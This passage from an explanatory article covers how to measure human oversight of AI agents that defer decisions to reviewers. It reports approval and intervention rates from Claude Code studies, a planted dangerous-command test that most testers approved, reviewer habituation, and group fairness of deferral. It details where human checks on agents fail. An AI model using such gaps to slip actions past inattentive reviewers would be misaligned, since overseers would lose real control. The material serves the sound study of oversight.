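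A catch rate should also be reported with a false-alarm rate, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every planted error. In the running example, the false-alarm rate comes from the 14 good proposals that reviewers overturn.

Both an approval rate and a planted-error test exist for Claude Code, a coding agent. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of permission prompts. That rate could simply mean that nearly all the actions were safe. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of commands, only 0.1 percentage points less than a reviewer who approves everything without looking.

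A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced the text of one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If the reviewers in the running example caught 13.6% of the 60 bad proposals and never overturned a good one, the realised gain would be 0.8 points instead of 4.

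Developers may do better than this on their own projects, where they have more to lose. However, the testers may have been more careful than usual because they knew they were being evaluated, though not for what. The result is still strong evidence that a person can click "approve" without reviewing anything, which is a reason not to count every approval as a review.

Anthropic used this result to support a change to its own product. An automated check now replaces most permission prompts by default for many users, and it blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. That is a convincing advantage in catching dangerous commands, but a full comparison would also need the share of safe commands that each method blocks. A report on a system with such a check should count the check's blocks separately from human interventions. Otherwise, the review rate will appear to stay high after people have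 stopped reviewing.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a draft framework that grades AI agents by how independently they act, and the results of such tests would affect the grade. An agent whose settings require human approval for every important action keeps the matching grade only if the logs show real scrutiny, such as time spent on each case and some edits and rejections. If reviewers approve reflexively, the agent moves to a more autonomous grade whatever its settings are. Planted errors are one of the proposed tests. Hsu and colleagues want workers protected from punitive use of the results, and they leave open whether a reviewer's catch rate predicts how that person will handle an unusual case in real work.

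Planted errors suit single decisions better than long tasks, where the mistake may lie in how several steps fit together. For long tasks, Reid and colleagues suggest asking reviewers to reconstruct a sample of finished tasks: what happened, why, and where someone could have stepped in. A reviewer who can't do that afterwards probably couldn't have intervened at the time.

### What published rates from deployed agents show

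Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) contains the largest published set of figures on how people supervise agents, covering millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. New users of Claude Code let it run without approving any actions in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

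Anthropic interprets this as users switching from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, and fewer approvals don't necessarily mean less oversight. But people who use the tool 750 times may have worked differently from the start, or may give it harder tasks.

Counting every interruption as a caught error would also greatly overstate what supervision achieved. The most common reason for interrupting, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone.

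The study also measures unsupervised running per session but interruptions per turn, so the two rates can't be added or compared directly. If a session had 20 turns and interruptions were independent, an interruption rate of 5% per turn would mean that 64% of sessions had at least one interruption, and a rate of 9% would mean that 85% did.

The study estimates that humans had some involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex ones, for agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models. These are upper limits because the AI model that classified the calls sometimes mistakenly labeled them as having human involvement. Some customers may have people review the work later, which Anthropic's data would not show.

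One of the study's results covers both interventions and outcomes. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The higher success rate makes inattention a less likely explanation for the fall in interventions but doesn't rule it out, because an AI model judged the successes and the intervention figure covers all sessions, not only the hardest.

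*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects in 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Requests for changes fell from 11.2% in the earliest tenth of reviews to 5.6% in the latest tenth, and comments per review fell by 22% over the same span. The approval rate for human-written code in the same projects did not rise, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

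Yu and colleagues consider whether reviewers learned that the agents were reliable, felt pressure to approve because of a growing backlog, or had got used to approving. They favour the third explanation because comments fell as approvals rose. This is weak evidence, because reviewers also have less to comment on when the code is better. They had no measure of code quality, and all four agents they compared were updated during the period. Planting defects in the code could have helped them distinguish better code from less careful review.

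In the same study, the median time between submission and review more than tripled, from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Most of the increase was probably time spent waiting rather than looking at the code. A log should therefore record when each case arrived, when the reviewer opened it, and when the reviewer decided.

None of these studies can provide an abstention gain, because they have no record of which actions were wrong. An operator can use the rates they report to see how people's habits change and to plan reviewers' time. The rates would be harmful as targets, because a team told to match a published approval rate of 97% could do so by approving actions without checking them.

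### A complete report

The table shows a completed report for one day of the running example. The last column gives the basis for each figure. This idea comes from Hsu and colleagues, who label every entry in their profiles as measured, taken from the system's settings, taken from a document, stated by a named owner, or absent. Figures in brackets after a risk or gain are 95% intervals.

| Item | Running example | Basis |
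|---|---|---|
| Period | One working day, 1,000 decisions | Log |
| Threshold | 85% confidence, fixed beforehand | Settings |
| Coverage | 80% (800 accepted) | Log |
| Always-act risk | 10% (8.2% to 12.0%) | Recorded proposals and later outcomes |
| Selective risk | 5% (3.6% to 6.7%) | Accepted decisions and later outcomes |
| Abstention gain | 5 points (3.6 to 6.4) | Calculated |
| Reviewer error | 10% (6.2% to 15.0%) | Reviewed decisions and later outcomes |
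| System risk | 6% (4.6% to 7.7%) | Calculated |
| Realised gain | 4 points | Calculated |
| Review rate | 24% (200 deferred, 40 audited) | Log |
| Intervention rate | 6.8% of decisions, 34% of deferred cases | Log |
| Result of interventions | 54 errors corrected, 14 good proposals overturned | Log and later outcomes |
| Planted errors caught | 45 of 50 (78% to 97%) | Ten-day test |
| Review hours | 32 on deferred cases, 6.4 on audits | Time records |
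| Cost | $2,400 for review, $12,000 for remaining errors | Assumes $10 a review, $200 an error |
| Queue age | 10 minutes on average, 95% under 29 minutes | Queueing model |
| Unreviewed share | 0 of 200 deferred cases | Log |
| Default if unreviewed | Block payments, carry out the rest | Settings |
| Source of labels | Outcomes confirmed within 30 days for all 1,000 | Supplier and customer records |

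Queue age here is the time from deferral to decision, and a live report should give the measured value rather than a modeled one. Reid and colleagues recommend tracking it along with five other reviewer measures: approvals per hour, time per case, the share of cases that reviewers escalate, the share they override, and the share of planted errors they catch. Reid and colleagues also recommend a maximum workload for each reviewer. When the queue exceeds it, the operator should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

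The source of labels affects how far readers can trust the rest of the table. Here, someone eventually learns the right answer for every decision, so the report can't be complete for a month. If the only source were the daily audit of 40 accepted decisions, and one day's audit found two errors, the measured selective risk would still be 5%, but the interval would run from 0.6% to 17%, too wide to show that the gain was positive. After 20 days, the audits would cover 800 decisions and the interval would be as narrow as the one in the table.

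Some of these figures should never appear alone:

- The abstention gain needs coverage and both of the risks that produce it.
- Selective risk needs coverage and the number of accepted decisions.
- An intervention or approval rate needs the share of planted errors caught. Tang and colleagues likewise warn that an acceptance rate alone cannot represent an agent's value in use.
- System risk needs the cost of review and the unreviewed share.

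The report also needs an expiry date and a list of changes that would invalidate it sooner. In Hsu and colleagues' framework, a new model, a more consequential type of action or the removal of an important control can void a profile. For a system that defers, a new threshold or a new review team should also void it.

### Breaking the figures down by group

Averages can hide a group that deferral doesn't help. The next table splits the running example into two groups of customers. The totals are the same as before, and reviewers get 10% of deferred cases wrong in both groups.

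| | Group A | Group B | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Deferral rate | 17.5% | 30% | 20% |
| Always-act risk | 8.8% | 15% | 10% |
| Selective risk | 2.9% | 15% | 5% |
| Abstention gain | 5.9 points | 0 points | 5 points |
| System risk | 4.1% | 13.5% | 6% |

The system defers Group B's cases more often, but it chooses which of them to defer no better than chance. The two groups' error rates differ by about 6 points without deferral, 12 points among accepted decisions, and more than 9 points after review. Deferral therefore widens the gap, even though it makes neither group's results worse.

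This can happen when a confidence score is accurate on average but not within each group. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) describe how it might arise in lending, where patchy or biased credit histories make predictions less certain for groups that lenders have served badly in the past. They cite earlier research in which letting a classifier abstain widened the accuracy gap between groups and could lower accuracy for the group that already had the worst results.

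In a legal analysis, Sargeant and colleagues conclude that a neutral-looking uncertainty threshold risks unlawful discrimination under the UK's Equality Act 2010. Being sent to manual review more often can itself be a disadvantage, because the applicant waits longer and the outcome depends on which loan officer picks up the file. In the kind of abstention Sargeant and colleagues study, the officer doesn't see the system's prediction. They consider it legally safer to show the prediction with a warning, but are unsure whether this leads to better decisions. A report should therefore state whether reviewers see the prediction.

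Deferral rates can differ between groups without any group being treated unfairly. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) tests models that predict whether pupils will answer a question correctly. When the models abstained on 20% of cases overall, the rates for female, male and unspecified-gender pupils were all between 19% and 22%. By school year, they ranged from 15–18% for younger pupils to 22–29% for older ones. The paper does not treat the gap between school years as unfair, since it judges that no group's rate was out of proportion to how hard its cases were. An operator needs each group's risk as well as its deferral rate to check such an explanation.

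Setting a stricter threshold for Group B would probably not lower its selective risk to the same 5%, because the group's confidence scores don't indicate which decisions are wrong. It would also send even more of the group's cases to review. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) proposes a method for capping every group's error rate, and warns that a group with more errors will then get fewer answers from the system. It recommends monitoring both coverage and risk by group.

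Reports can usefully break results down by category and outcome, as well as by groups of people. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) compared several deferral methods on tasks such as detecting hate speech, and all of them deferred the rarer category disproportionately often, which gives reviewers an unrepresentative mix of cases. A breakdown by outcome can also reveal differences in the quality of review. The ICO's recruitment guidance describes a hiring manager who weighs up a successful candidate's answers but rejects another candidate with one click because of a low automated score, and both applications would count as reviewed.

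Small groups need longer reporting periods. Group B has 21 errors in 140 accepted decisions in a single day, so the interval for its selective risk runs from about 10% to 22%.

### Reading changes over time

The abstention gain can rise because the system is getting worse, so a chart of the gain alone can make a decline look like an improvement. If always-act risk increases from 10% to 18% and selective risk from 5% to 9%, the gain grows from 5 to 9 points. With 1,000 decisions a day and coverage still at 80%, the system carries out 72 wrong decisions a day instead of 40.

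Steady coverage is a warning here, because if the cases had become harder and the confidence score had reflected it, more of them would have fallen below the threshold. The operator can find out whether the cases or the model changed by running the current model on an old set of labelled cases. If the results match the earlier ones, the cases changed.

The table compares this pattern with five others. Reviewers misjudge 10% of the cases they examine, except in the row where they stop checking. In that row they catch 18 of the 60 bad proposals and overturn no good ones.

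| What happens | Coverage | Always-act risk | Selective risk | Abstention gain | Intervention rate | System risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 10% | 5% | 5 points | 6.8% | 6.0% |
| Errors become more common | 80% | 18% | 9% | 9 points | 10.6% | 9.2% |
| The system improves | 80% | 6% | 2.5% | 3.5 points | 5.2% | 4.0% |
| The operator tightens the threshold | 60% | 10% | 4% | 6 points | 10.1% | 6.4% |
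| The score gets worse at finding errors | 80% | 10% | 8% | 2 points | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| Reviewers stop checking carefully | 80% | 10% | 5% | 5 points | 1.8% | 8.2% |
| Half the deferred cases go through unreviewed | 80% | 10% | 5% | 5 points | 3.4% | 8.0% |

The gain rises in two rows, and system risk rises in both, but the gain falls when the system improves. The intervention rate falls in four rows, and an operator who took that as a sign of a maturing system would be right in only one.

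System risk moves in the right direction in every row, but it takes a month to measure in the example because it depends on labels. The unreviewed share and the queue age are available sooner, on the same day, and planted errors can reveal careless review within a week or two. A fall in the score's ability to find errors is harder to detect early. The intervention rate drops only from 6.8% to 4.9%, and a daily audit of 40 would take weeks to confirm the clearest sign, a rise in errors among accepted decisions.

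As another early warning, Yu and colleagues suggest a second inspection whenever one reviewer approves many cases in a row. How useful this is depends on how often reviewers normally approve. In the running example, they approve 66% of deferred cases, so any given 20 cases would all be approved by chance about once in 4,000 times, and a run that long deserves a look. Where people approve 97% of requests, as in Claude Code, 20 consecutive approvals would occur more than half the time even if everyone were paying attention.
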